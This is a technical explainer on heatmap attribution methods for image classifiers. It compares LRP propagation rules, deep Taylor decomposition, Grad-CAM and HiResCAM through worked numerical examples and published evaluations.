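To see why, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. An active ReLU neuron without a bias has an activation equal to the sum of its contributions, which is the denominator in LRP-0. The two cancel:

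$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\, a_j c_j = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, c_j$$

So $c_i$ is the sum of $w_{ij} c_j$ over the active neurons above. The backward pass computes gradients in the same way, starting from the same value, $c = 1$ at the class score. Each pixel's relevance is therefore its value times its gradient.

In a network with biases, LRP-0 still equals gradient × input if the denominator includes the bias, but the bias then receives part of the relevance, so the pixels' relevances no longer add up to the score. If the denominator leaves out the bias, they do add up to the score, but LRP-0 no longer equals gradient × input.

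Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2018), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for deep neural networks*, proved a more general result for the ε rule, a version of LRP-0 with a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator. When the constant is negligible, the rule multiplies each input by a modified gradient, which replaces each activation function's derivative with the function's output divided by its input. For ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, so the modified and ordinary gradients are equal. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, an input of 5 gives a derivative of about 0.007 but a ratio of about 0.2, so the ε-rule map can differ greatly from one that multiplies each input by the ordinary gradient.

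In a ReLU network, an LRP-0 map is the plain gradient multiplied by the photograph, so it keeps the gradient's fine-grained pattern. The multiplication can also make the map look more like the photograph for reasons unrelated to the network. If LRP maps are cleaner than gradient maps, the cause must be one of the other LRP rules.

### Rules that limit cancellation

In the small example, a score of 2 was split into 6 and −4. Deep networks have thousands of contributions that nearly cancel in this way, and the relevance at a pixel can be a small difference between large numbers. The other propagation rules reduce this effect.

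The ε rule shrinks the relevance that passes through each neuron. With $z_j = \sum_k a_k w_{kj}$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The constant prevents division by zero. If it is large, it also absorbs relevance, most of all at neurons with a weak total input. Suppose we apply LRP-0 to the top layer of the example and the ε rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ to the layer below. The neuron $h_1$, with an input of 3, passes on three quarters of its relevance, while $h_2$, with an input of 1, passes on half. The map is (4, −2.25), which sums to 1.75, so conservation holds only approximately.

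The γ rule gives positive weights extra influence:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^{+})}\, R_j$$

The symbol $w^{+}$ means the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, positive weights are doubled. The contributions to $h_1$ become 8 and −1, so $x_1$ receives 8/7 of $h_1$'s relevance and $x_2$ receives −1/7. The contributions to $h_2$ become −2 and 6. With LRP-0 still at the top, the map is about (3.93, −1.93). As $\gamma$ grows, the shares from negative contributions shrink toward 0. In the limit, all of $h_1$'s relevance of 3 goes to $x_1$, all of $h_2$'s relevance of −1 goes to $x_2$, and the map is (3, −1).

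The αβ rule treats the two signs separately. (Its α has nothing to do with Grad-CAM's weights.)

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^{+}}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^{+}} - \beta\, \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^{-}}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^{-}} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $(\cdot)^{-}$ is the size of a negative contribution. The positive contributions share $\alpha$ times the neuron's relevance, and the negative ones share $-\beta$ times it. A neuron with contributions of both signs therefore passes on exactly the relevance it received. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, negative contributions receive nothing. This is the z+ rule, which is also the limit of the γ rule.

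Applying the z+ rule at every layer of the example gives (2, 0). At the top, only $h_1$ contributes positively, so it receives the whole score. Only $x_1$ contributes positively to $h_1$, so it receives all of $h_1$'s relevance.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 throughout | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| LRP-0 at the top, ε = 1 below | 4 | −2.25 | 1.75 |
| LRP-0 at the top, γ = 1 below | 3.93 | −1.93 | 2 |
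| LRP-0 at the top, γ → ∞ below | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 throughout | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| z+ rule throughout | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Apart from the ε map, they all add up to 2, so conservation cannot tell us which one to believe.

We can compare the rules by removing one input at a time. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score from 2 to −3, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it from 2 to 4. On this test the true effects are therefore 5 and −2, which don't add up to the score. The γ rule with $\gamma = 1$ comes quite close to these values. LRP-0 exaggerates the effect of $x_2$ because it extends the local gradient to zero, past the point where $h_2$ switches off. The z+ rule misses the effect of $x_2$ entirely. The ranking could easily be different for another network, but the example shows that rules with the same total can assign very different relevance to a single input.

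### A separate rule for the pixels

All of these rules multiply a weight by an activation, which causes problems at the pixel layer. If black is stored as 0, a black pixel contributes nothing and gets no relevance, even if the network recognizes a zebra by its black stripes. Many networks instead use pixel values shifted so that an average grey is 0. Dark pixels then have negative values, so a positive weight no longer means a positive contribution.

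The bounded rule, which comes from the work of Montavon and colleagues, uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take:

$$R_p = \sum_j \frac{(x_p - x^{\min})\, w_{pj}^{+} + (x^{\max} - x_p)\, w_{pj}^{-}}{\sum_q \left[ (x_q - x^{\min})\, w_{qj}^{+} + (x^{\max} - x_q)\, w_{qj}^{-} \right]}\, R_j$$

The symbol $w^{-}$ denotes the size of a negative weight. A pixel receives relevance through a positive weight for being brighter than the minimum, and through a negative weight for being darker than the maximum. Both terms are positive or zero, so they cannot cancel each other.

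Suppose the inputs of the small network can range from 0 to 3, and the z+ rule has given $h_1$ the whole score of 2. The bounded rule's terms for $h_1$ are $(2-0)\cdot 2 = 4$ and $(3-1)\cdot 1 = 2$, so the map is about (1.33, 0.67). The second input now supports the class, although removing it raises the score. This is because the bounded rule effectively compares $x_2$ with 3, the value that lowers $h_1$ most, and at 3 the score would fall to −6. Whether $x_2 = 1$ is evidence for the class therefore depends on the value it is compared with.

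*Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, a manual page for the LRP software library Zennit, describes the bounded rule as a common choice for a network's first layer.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. Many practitioners now combine several, because the layers pose different problems.

Negative contributions near the top of the network help separate one class from another. The scores $h_1$, $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_1 - 5h_2$ from the previous section all had the same guided backpropagation map. Applying the z+ rule in every layer gives (3, 0) for the first score and (2, 0) for the second, which is the same map apart from its brightness. Using LRP-0 in the top layer and $\gamma \to \infty$ below it gives (3, 0), (3, −1) and (3, −5) for the three scores. The positive-only rule therefore loses the evidence of $h_2$ only when it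 is applied in the top layer.

LRP-0 reintroduces the gradient's noise in the convolutional layers, so a rule that favours positive contributions makes more sense there. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of microscope images of tissue, used the ε rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected classification layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers.

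Some rules also lower the effective resolution. Zennit offers a "flat" rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, as though all the inputs and weights were the same. If the first layer of the network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used this rule, each neuron in it would spread its relevance evenly over 7 × 7 pixels. The map would still have one value per pixel, but nearby pixels would differ only because of how these squares overlap.

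The drawback of combining rules is that two people can explain the same prediction with LRP and get different heatmaps, depending on which rules they combine. Test results for one combination are also weak evidence about another.

### How strong β and γ should be

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, worked out how large relevances can become. They write each layer's rule as a matrix whose entries are the fractions of each neuron's relevance that go to each of its inputs. Multiplying these matrices gives the heatmap, as multiplying matrices of derivatives gives the gradient.

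The fractions for each neuron add up to 1 whatever the size of its weights. This gives limits for the αβ rule that don't depend on the weights at all. If the starting relevance is 1 and the network has $n$ layers, then

$$\text{sum of positive relevances} \le 2^{n-1}(1+\beta)^{n}, \qquad \text{sum of negative relevances} \ge -2^{n-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{n-1}.$$

With $\beta = 0$, the z+ rule, every relevance lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the small example gave (10, −8) for a score of 2, or 5 and −4 per unit of score. The limits for two layers are 8 and −4, so the negative entry is already at its limit.

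The equivalent limit for the gradient grows with the weights of every layer. Binder and colleagues compare the αβ rule to gradient clipping, a training technique that caps large gradients. The αβ rule's limit does not depend on the weights, but it can still be very loose. For 16 layers and $\beta = 1$, relevances can spread over a range of about 3.2 billion times the score.

They used these limits to study SmoothGrad and similar averaging methods. A smaller range guarantees that fewer noisy copies of the photograph are enough. To test this, they compared two independent averages of 25 noisy copies on ResNet50. The typical difference between the averages was 447 times larger for the squared gradient than for the z+ rule, but most of this gap came from a difference in scale. When they rescaled the averages to the same overall size, the ratio fell to 2.2, which still left the z+ rule with a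 clear lead. For $\beta = 1$, the rescaled ratio was about 1.0, which is no advantage.

The effect of these settings on faithfulness matters more than their effect on stability, because a stable map can still be wrong. Binder and colleagues removed parts of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how the score fell. They tested ResNet50, EfficientNet-V2-S (a newer convolutional network) and Swin-V2-Tiny (a transformer). Faithfulness became worse when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low. In an example with Swin-V2-Tiny, they present $\gamma = 10$ as too low and $\gamma = 1{,}000$ as suitable. The default $\gamma$ in Zennit is 0.25.

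A likely reason is that the denominator of the γ rule can come close to zero. If a neuron has contributions of 1 and −2, then $\gamma = 1$ turns them into 2 and −2, and the rule divides by zero. In a ReLU network this neuron is inactive and has no relevance to pass on. Transformers often use activation functions that let some negative values through, so the problem can occur there. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$ the denominator is 999, which is safely far from zero.

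At that setting, the γ rule is nearly the z+ rule, which missed $x_2$ in the small example. But that network has only two layers and little cancellation. In a deep network, noise from cancellation may distort the map more than losing negative evidence does, so no single value of $\gamma$ is right for all networks. The choice of $\gamma$ also affects how much of the map lies on the object, so tuning it for a tidy picture may give a different value from tuning it for faithfulness.

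### Batch normalization and skip connections

The formulas above are for networks in which each layer computes a weighted sum and applies ReLU. ResNet50 also has batch normalization and skip connections, so applying LRP to it requires choosing how to handle each.

Batch normalization rescales activations to make training more stable. When the trained network classifies a photograph, batch normalization multiplies each feature map by one fixed number and adds another. Binder and colleagues therefore merge it into a neighbouring convolution, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) instead pass the relevance through the batch normalization layer unaltered in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*.

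The two choices can give different maps. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −1 to a neuron, and batch normalization doubles the total of 4 and subtracts 6, which leaves 2. Suppose the neuron's relevance is also 2. If the relevance passes through batch normalization unchanged, LRP-0 gives the inputs 2.5 and −0.5. After merging, the contributions are 10 and −2, with a bias of −6. If the denominator includes the bias, the inputs get 10 and −2, and the bias gets the remaining −6. If it ignores the bias, the inputs get 2.5 and −0.5 again. When batch normalization multiplies by a negative number, merging also flips the sign of every weight, so the z+ and γ rules favour the opposite inputs.

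A skip connection carries the input of a block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output. ResNet50 has 16 such blocks. At each addition, LRP must divide the relevance between the two routes. Otsuki and colleagues consider an equal split and a split by absolute size:

$$R_{\text{skip}} = \frac{|h_{\text{skip}}|}{|h_{\text{skip}}| + |h_{\text{block}}|}\, R, \qquad R_{\text{block}} = \frac{|h_{\text{block}}|}{|h_{\text{skip}}| + |h_{\text{block}}|}\, R$$

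They chose the second for their method after preliminary experiments. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, use the same formula for every addition in a network. They note that the software that computes gradients doesn't store the terms of a sum, because the derivative is 1 for both, so their program has to recover the values from elsewhere in the network before it can divide the relevance.

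Suppose the skip connection carries 3, the block adds −1, and the relevance of the result is 2. LRP-0 assigns 3 to the skip connection and −1 to the block. The equal split gives 1 and 1, and the split by absolute size gives 1.5 and 0.5. All three conserve relevance, but the last two give the block positive relevance even though it reduced the activation. The absolute split has the same form as the rule that Bach and colleagues used to show that conservation can produce an implausible map. It avoids the growth in relevance that signed splits could cause over 16 blocks, but it hides negative evidence.

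Otsuki and colleagues rounded the relevances to a small number of levels because their raw maps tended to concentrate on irrelevant regions. Their published test results are for the rounded maps, so the rounding may account for part of the performance.

### The deep Taylor justification

So far the rules have had only intuition and test results behind them. Montavon and colleagues tried to derive them from a principle. They begin with a root point, an image similar to the photograph but with a class score of zero. For a photograph of a building, it could be the same scene with the building blurred out. The score can then be approximated by a first-order Taylor expansion:

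$$S(x) \approx \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

Each term is the relevance of one pixel, which is the difference between the pixel's value and its value at the root point $\tilde{x}$, multiplied by the score's sensitivity to that pixel at $\tilde{x}$.

Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and may fail, so deep Taylor decomposition finds a separate root point for each neuron, which is easy. For $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ at (2, 1), we can hold $x_2$ fixed and lower $x_1$, the input with the positive weight, until the neuron's output reaches zero at $x_1 = 0.5$. The z+ rule therefore attributes the entire change of 3 to $x_1$.

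Other root points give other rules. Lee and Millan Arias derive the ε rule by placing the root at zero for all inputs. For $h_1$, this gives 4 and −1, the same as LRP-0. The γ rule comes from lowering both inputs, with the positively weighted one lowered faster. The bounded rule moves each pixel towards its minimum or maximum value, whichever lowers the neuron's activation. Each rule follows from a choice of which input values represent the absence of the evidence.

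Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring a heatmap to be positive as well as conservative, so a score of zero gives an empty map. They acknowledge that this assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. The small network does contain some, because $h_2$ counts against the class, and leaving it out gives (2, 0).

The step from one layer to the next has another weakness, because the method has to treat a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant. In the example, the z+ rule gives $h_1$ a relevance of 2, or 2/3 of its activation. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers $h_1$ by 0.1, so a constant ratio would mean that the relevance falls by about 0.07. But the relevance of $h_1$ is the entire score, which falls by 0.4. The ratio also depends on $h_2$, which the method doesn't account for.

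Sixt and Landgraf (2022) found a more general problem in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The decomposition reduces to gradient × input if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, and the theory can justify any map if they can move with the input. They also checked the root points in practice and found that these lay outside the input's linear region, the region where the same neurons stay active and a ReLU network is linear. The gradient at such a root may therefore have little to do with the prediction.

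Deep Taylor decomposition helps explain what each propagation rule assumes, but it gives no independent reason to trust the resulting heatmap.

### Backward rules as a game

Deep Taylor decomposition also doesn't derive the general αβ rule, and the result of Ancona and colleagues doesn't cover it either. Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) derive the rule in *Playing the Network Backward* using a game between two players.

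Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the class score and traces paths down through the network, one neuron at a time, to the pixels. Each negative weight along a path reverses its sign, so a path with an even number of negative weights counts as evidence for the class, and a path with an odd number counts as evidence against it. Each pixel's value in the heatmap is the total weight of the paths that reach it as evidence for the class, minus the total weight of those that reach it as evidence against the class.

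In the first version of the game, the players only decide whether to stop or continue at each neuron, and the size of the weights determines where the path goes next. When both play optimally, the result is the gradient. In the second version, the players choose the route themselves. They receive a reward for spreading their choices over several routes, and a number called the temperature, $\tau$, sets the size of this reward. The probability of moving to input $i$ is then

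$$\pi(i) \propto (\text{contribution of } i)^{1/\tau},$$

within the positive or the negative contributions. At $\tau = 1$, contributions of 6 and 2 get probabilities of 75% and 25%, which are the shares under the αβ rule. At $\tau = 0.5$ they get 90% and 10%. The constant $\varepsilon$ becomes an exit that a player can take instead of following a weak contribution.

The proof covers the whole αβ family on ReLU networks. It shows that the gradient's paths follow the weights, while the αβ rule's paths follow the weights times the activations. It does not show which method is better, and *Playing the Network Backward* cautions that a network's architecture does not determine one particular game.

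Its experiments support this caution. On VGG16, a version of the game tuned for localization placed 68.5% of its relevance on the object, compared with 61.3% for the ε rule. On ResNet50, it placed 71.9% there, compared with 71.1% for the γ rule. The ordinary LRP rules did better on both networks in tests that removed pixels and tracked the score. Concentrating relevance on the strongest routes can remove evidence that the network used but that lies outside the object.

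### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP on more basic grounds. They argue that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same map, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They compare $f$, the network in which guided backpropagation ignored $x_2$, with a second network $g$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

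The networks differ only in where they subtract 1. The inner parts differ when $x_1$ is below 1, but both networks then output zero. At (3, 1) both output 1.

LRP-0 gives different maps for $f$ and $g$ if it leaves biases out of the denominator. In $f$, the contributions to the last neuron are 3 and −1, so the relevances are 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the contributions are 2 and −1, and the relevances are the same as the contributions. Both networks have the same gradient because the chain rule gives the same answer however one writes the function, but LRP's fractions do not obey the chain rule.

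This example depends on how LRP handles biases. If the denominator includes them, LRP-0 equals gradient × input and gives (3, −1) for both networks. LRP-0 is then invariant here, but it no longer conserves the score over the pixels, because the relevances add up to 2 while the score is 1.

Changing the treatment of biases doesn't rescue the other rules. Take inputs that are never negative, and compare $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ with

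$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Both networks compute $x_1$. At (2, 1), the z+ rule gives (2, 0) for the first network. In the second, it assigns the whole score to the first hidden neuron, which divides it two to one between the inputs, so the map is about (1.33, 0.67). A third of the relevance therefore goes to $x_2$, which has no effect on the score. LRP-0 gives (2, 0) for both networks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that some newer LRP rules for attention layers also violate implementation invariance.

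A defender of LRP can reply that an explanation may depend on how a network computes its answer. If two students reach the same result by different methods, accounts of their reasoning should differ. The second network does add $x_2$ before subtracting it again. Montavon and colleagues already distinguished methods that treat the network as a function from methods that pass messages through its structure. *Playing the Network Backward* treats the routes through the network as the real object of study and the heatmap as a projection of them.

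The reply is reasonable up to a point, but it suits a description of the routes better than a heatmap. The map (1.33, 0.67) shows only that $x_2$ supports the class, which is false on any reading because the network adds $x_2$ and then subtracts it. The z+ rule produced this error by dropping the subtraction, so the map also fails to describe the computation. Heatmaps can also differ because batch normalization was merged into a convolution or because of how a library treats biases, and it is hard to defend such differences as differences in how the network reasons. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training can arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance, depending on where it started.

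Finding out which pixels would change the score if altered requires a method that gives the same answer for equivalent networks. A method without this property is acceptable for studying a network's internal routes, but researchers who use it this way should examine the relevances of hidden neurons as well as pixels.

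## Comparing the methods at the same layer and resolution

Comparisons between Grad-CAM and pixel-level methods usually vary both the backward rule and the layer where the backward pass stops. In the Grad-CAM paper's occlusion test, Grad-CAM stopped at the last spatial layer, while guided backpropagation used a different rule and continued to the pixels. Guided backpropagation's lower score could have come from its rule or from the extra layers.

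Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), separate the two by writing the network as one function inside another:

$$S(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

A heatmap method explains only $f_{\text{explain}}$, with the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as its input. For a pixel-level method, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing and $f_{\text{explain}}$ is the whole network. For Grad-CAM on VGG16, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all thirteen convolutional layers, so Grad-CAM explains only the three fully connected layers. On ResNet50, it explains only the average pooling and one fully connected layer.

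This is much easier because the gradient passes through few layers where noise could build up. But the map doesn't show how the pixels produced the activations in the last spatial layer.

### Stopping at any layer

Any of these methods can stop at any layer if we treat the activations there as the input. For gradient × input, this means multiplying each activation by its gradient and adding up the feature maps at each cell:

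$$M_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ij}^k\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

For LRP, we stop the backward pass early and sum the relevance of all the neurons at each cell. The total relevance is the same at every layer, so a 14 × 14 map sums to the same class score as a 224 × 224 one.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, used this freedom to set the resolution of LRP heatmaps. They chose a cut-off layer below which the network's weights no longer affect the map. Each neuron at the cut-off spreads its relevance evenly over its receptive field, which has the same effect as using the flat rule in every layer below. A higher cut-off gives a coarser map.

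Bach and colleagues wanted to compare a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that classifies a photograph from a summary of many small patches. Earlier LRP maps for the Fisher vector classifier could assign relevance only to whole patches, so they looked coarser than the network's maps for reasons unrelated to what either classifier had learned. Each patch description records edges in a 4 × 4 grid of bins, and Bach and colleagues used this layout to make the maps sixteen times finer.

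They interpret the coarse maps as showing which part of an image a classifier focuses on, and the fine maps as showing which visual cues it uses there. In a photograph of a dog in snow, the Fisher vector classifier responded to the dog's eyes and to black pebbles that looked like eyes, while the network responded to a structure that resembled a dog's face. They based these readings on inspecting the maps visually and did not test whether the fine detail was faithful.

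### Four photographs in a grid

Rao, Böhle and Schiele compared methods numerically at matching layers. Their 2022 experiments used VGG11 and ResNet18 and left out LRP. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), they added LRP and moved to the deeper VGG19 and ResNet152.

They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid of 448 × 448 pixels. The network had classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. For the class of one photograph, the localization score is the share of the positive values in the heatmap that fall on that photograph's quarter of the grid:

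$$L = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{quarter}} M^{+}(p)}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{grid}} M^{+}(p)}$$

A map with the same value everywhere scores 0.25, the chance level, and a perfect map scores 1. The researchers computed 2,000 maps per method for each test setting. They applied each method at the pixels, at a middle layer (the ninth convolutional layer in VGG19) and at the last spatial layer. They enlarged the smaller maps to the size of the grid by bilinear interpolation.

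At the input pixels, positive values from guided backpropagation, the plain gradient and gradient × input were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it, while LRP localized well. At the last spatial layer, gradient × input did about as well as Grad-CAM, so its poor result at the pixels came largely from propagating the gradient back through the earlier layers.

This agreement is mathematically expected on ResNet152, because both methods reduce to CAM in a network that ends with global average pooling and one fully connected layer. The result on VGG19 is more informative because that network has several fully connected layers.

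At the last layer, gradient × input matched Grad-CAM, but guided backpropagation still scored lower. In networks that end with an average, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each assign the same value to every cell in that layer, which gives a score of exactly 0.25. Neither method multiplies the gradient by the activations, so their maps don't show which cells responded to the photograph. On VGG19, both maps were noisy and only slightly concentrated on the correct quarter.

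Applying Grad-CAM to the pixels shows how much it depends on its usual layer. Its feature maps are then the photograph's red, green and blue values, and each colour receives a single weight, so the result is essentially a recoloured photograph. Its maps at this layer highlighted edges in all four photographs, and the median score was below chance.

Rao and colleagues found the same trends across the layers of seven networks, including ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. Gradient × input improved steadily towards the last layer, Grad-CAM localized poorly except near the last layer, and LRP localized well throughout. They conclude that, for most methods, maps computed closer to the output localize better but are coarser and leave more of the network unexplained.

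The grid test only checks whether the heatmap falls on the correct quarter of the grid, so a plain square covering the whole photograph in that quarter would receive a perfect score. LRP's high score at the pixel level therefore doesn't show whether it marks the right pixels within the photograph.

The test also assumes that the other three photographs contain no evidence for the class. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering parts of the second dog changed the score for the first dog's breed, so a faithful map should mark both dogs. To study such cases systematically, Rao and colleagues sorted the maps by localization score and averaged them in groups, down to the worst 2%. In the worst groups, Grad-CAM and gradient × input at the last layer often highlighted another photograph with features that resembled the requested class, so some maps with low scores may still be faithful.

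### Photographs that cannot affect the score

A second test removes this uncertainty by ensuring that the score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. Rao and colleagues pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own copy of the classification layers. They also place a photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner. A faithful map for the top-left score must still leave that corner empty.

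Guided backpropagation, the plain gradient, gradient × input and LRP all performed almost perfectly on this test. The gradient methods pass easily because a pixel with no connection to the score has a gradient of exactly zero. Guided backpropagation passes for the same reason, although it can also assign zero to inputs that do matter. Rao and colleagues consider passing the test necessary for a good method, but not sufficient.

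Grad-CAM at its usual layer did worse here than on the ordinary grid, because it highlighted both copies of the class. For example, suppose a feature map responds to butterfly wings, and the grid has butterflies at the top left and bottom right. Its activations in the four quarters are 4, 0, 0 and 4, and the gradients of the top-left score are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by this number, which gives 1, 0, 0 and 1. Half of the heatmap lies on a butterfly that had no effect on the score. Multiplying the activations by the gradients cell by cell gives 4, 0, 0 and 0, which correctly highlights only the top-left butterfly.

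The same error can occur in ordinary networks, which don't have disconnected quarters, whenever the classification layers treat locations differently. Rao and colleagues mention models that learn to rely on one fixed region of the image. For example, the horse classifier in the first section might respond to a watermark only in the lower left corner. If similar lettering appeared on a fence elsewhere in the image, Grad-CAM could highlight both the watermark and the fence lettering.

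### HiResCAM's repair

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) had already identified the averaging step as a fault. HiResCAM omits that step and multiplies each activation by its own gradient. The result is gradient × input at the last spatial layer, which is the formula for $M_{ij}$ above.

The "cat" example from the first section shows the difference. The feature map for pointed ears had activations of 4, 0, 2 and 1 and gradients of 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The map for a dog's muzzle had activations of 0, 5, 0 and 5 and gradients of −0.1, −0.3, −0.4 and 0.

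| Before the final ReLU | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| HiResCAM | 3.2 | −1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The muzzle activation in cell 4 has a gradient of zero, so a small change to it would not affect the score. Grad-CAM still gives it a negative weight, because the muzzle feature map's average gradient is negative. HiResCAM leaves it out, so the cell's value becomes positive.

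Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last spatial layer. In such a network, the gradient at each cell is the weight $w_{ij}^k$ in that layer, so

$$S = b + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k = b + \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}.$$

The heatmap shows the terms that the network adds up. If the example came from such a network, the cells would contribute 3.1 to the score, but the Grad-CAM values add up to 1.5.

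The guarantee covers fewer networks than the paper's title suggests. It does not apply to VGG16, because VGG16 has three fully connected layers. Standard ResNets and DenseNets average each feature map before the fully connected layer, which makes HiResCAM and Grad-CAM identical. To see a difference, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without this averaging. HiResCAM's heatmap has the same number of cells as Grad-CAM's, despite the "high resolution" in the method's name. The proof covers the contributions of those cells, not those of the pixels beneath them.

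On the variant networks, Draelos and Carin report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used is zero in every class. This follows from the proof, so it isn't independent evidence. In their other comparisons, Grad-CAM localized better, although it is the less faithful method. With the ResNet-34 variant, Grad-CAM's maps had an average overlap of 31.8% with the outlines of the objects, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the two shapes cover. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps and, for most classes, judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object.

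Draelos and Carin reject overlap with the object as a measure of faithfulness, which is consistent with the watermark example. In their chest scan examples, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall. Both methods were applied to the same network, so only the choice of method made it appear that the network had relied on the wrong organ.

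### Why LRP localizes well at every layer

On the grid, LRP seems to avoid the trade-off between depth and localization. Rao and colleagues used the ε rule with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the bounded rule at the pixels. To find out what this combination contributed, they replaced the z+ rule with the γ rule and tried γ values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25. LRP localized poorly with values up to 0.01, particularly at the pixels, but well at every layer with 0.1 and 0.25.

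They explain this by the signs of the relevances. Suppose that, at the last spatial layer, a neuron in the correct quarter has a relevance of 3 and a neuron in another quarter has −1. Each received contributions of 6 and −5 from the layer below, so each had a total input of 1. The two rules pass the relevance on as follows:

| Rule | From the neuron with 3 | From the neuron with −1 | Localization score |
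|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 18 and −15 | −6 and 5 | 18 / 23 = 0.78 |
| z+ rule | 3 and 0 | −1 and 0 | 3 / 3 = 1 |

LRP-0 turns part of the negative relevance in the wrong quarter into positive relevance, and the localization score counts only positive values. Over many layers, this mixing of signs brings the score close to chance. The z+ rule preserves the sign of the relevance each neuron passes down, so a quarter that is negative at the last spatial layer stays negative down to the pixels.

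LRP therefore gets its localization from the last spatial layer, where the ε rule does about as well as gradient × input. The convolutional layers spread the relevance over finer and finer locations but can do little to correct it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the maps leave out the negative contributions in those layers, which are part of what the network computes. Their results support the region LRP highlights, but do not show that the fine detail within it is more faithful than the detail in a noisy gradient map.

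The z+ rule is also sensitive to how the network computes its scores. In the disconnected test, Rao and colleagues added a layer to VGG19 with two extra neurons. Both collected the activations from the three irrelevant photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign, and their effects cancelled exactly in the next layer. The network's output stayed the same, but the z+ rule followed only the positive neuron and sent almost all of the relevance to the irrelevant photographs. The earlier example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ shows the same weakness. The modified network is artificial, but it shows that LRP's near-perfect result on the disconnected test depends on how the network computes its output.

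### Blurring a pixel-level map

If a pixel-level map is noisy but correct on average, blurring it should recover the correct regions. Rao and colleagues tested this on gradient × input and integrated gradients. The latter method, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient over a series of images between a baseline and the photograph, then multiplies that average by the photograph minus the baseline.

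Blurring greatly improved both methods on VGG19. With a blur window of 257 pixels, integrated gradients at the pixels localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though it explained the whole network. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same images. The table gives the rank correlation between their localization scores:

| Blur window (pixels) | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
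| None | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 17 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

This correlation compares how the two methods rank the images, so it does not show that the maps agree cell by cell, although the examples in the paper look similar.

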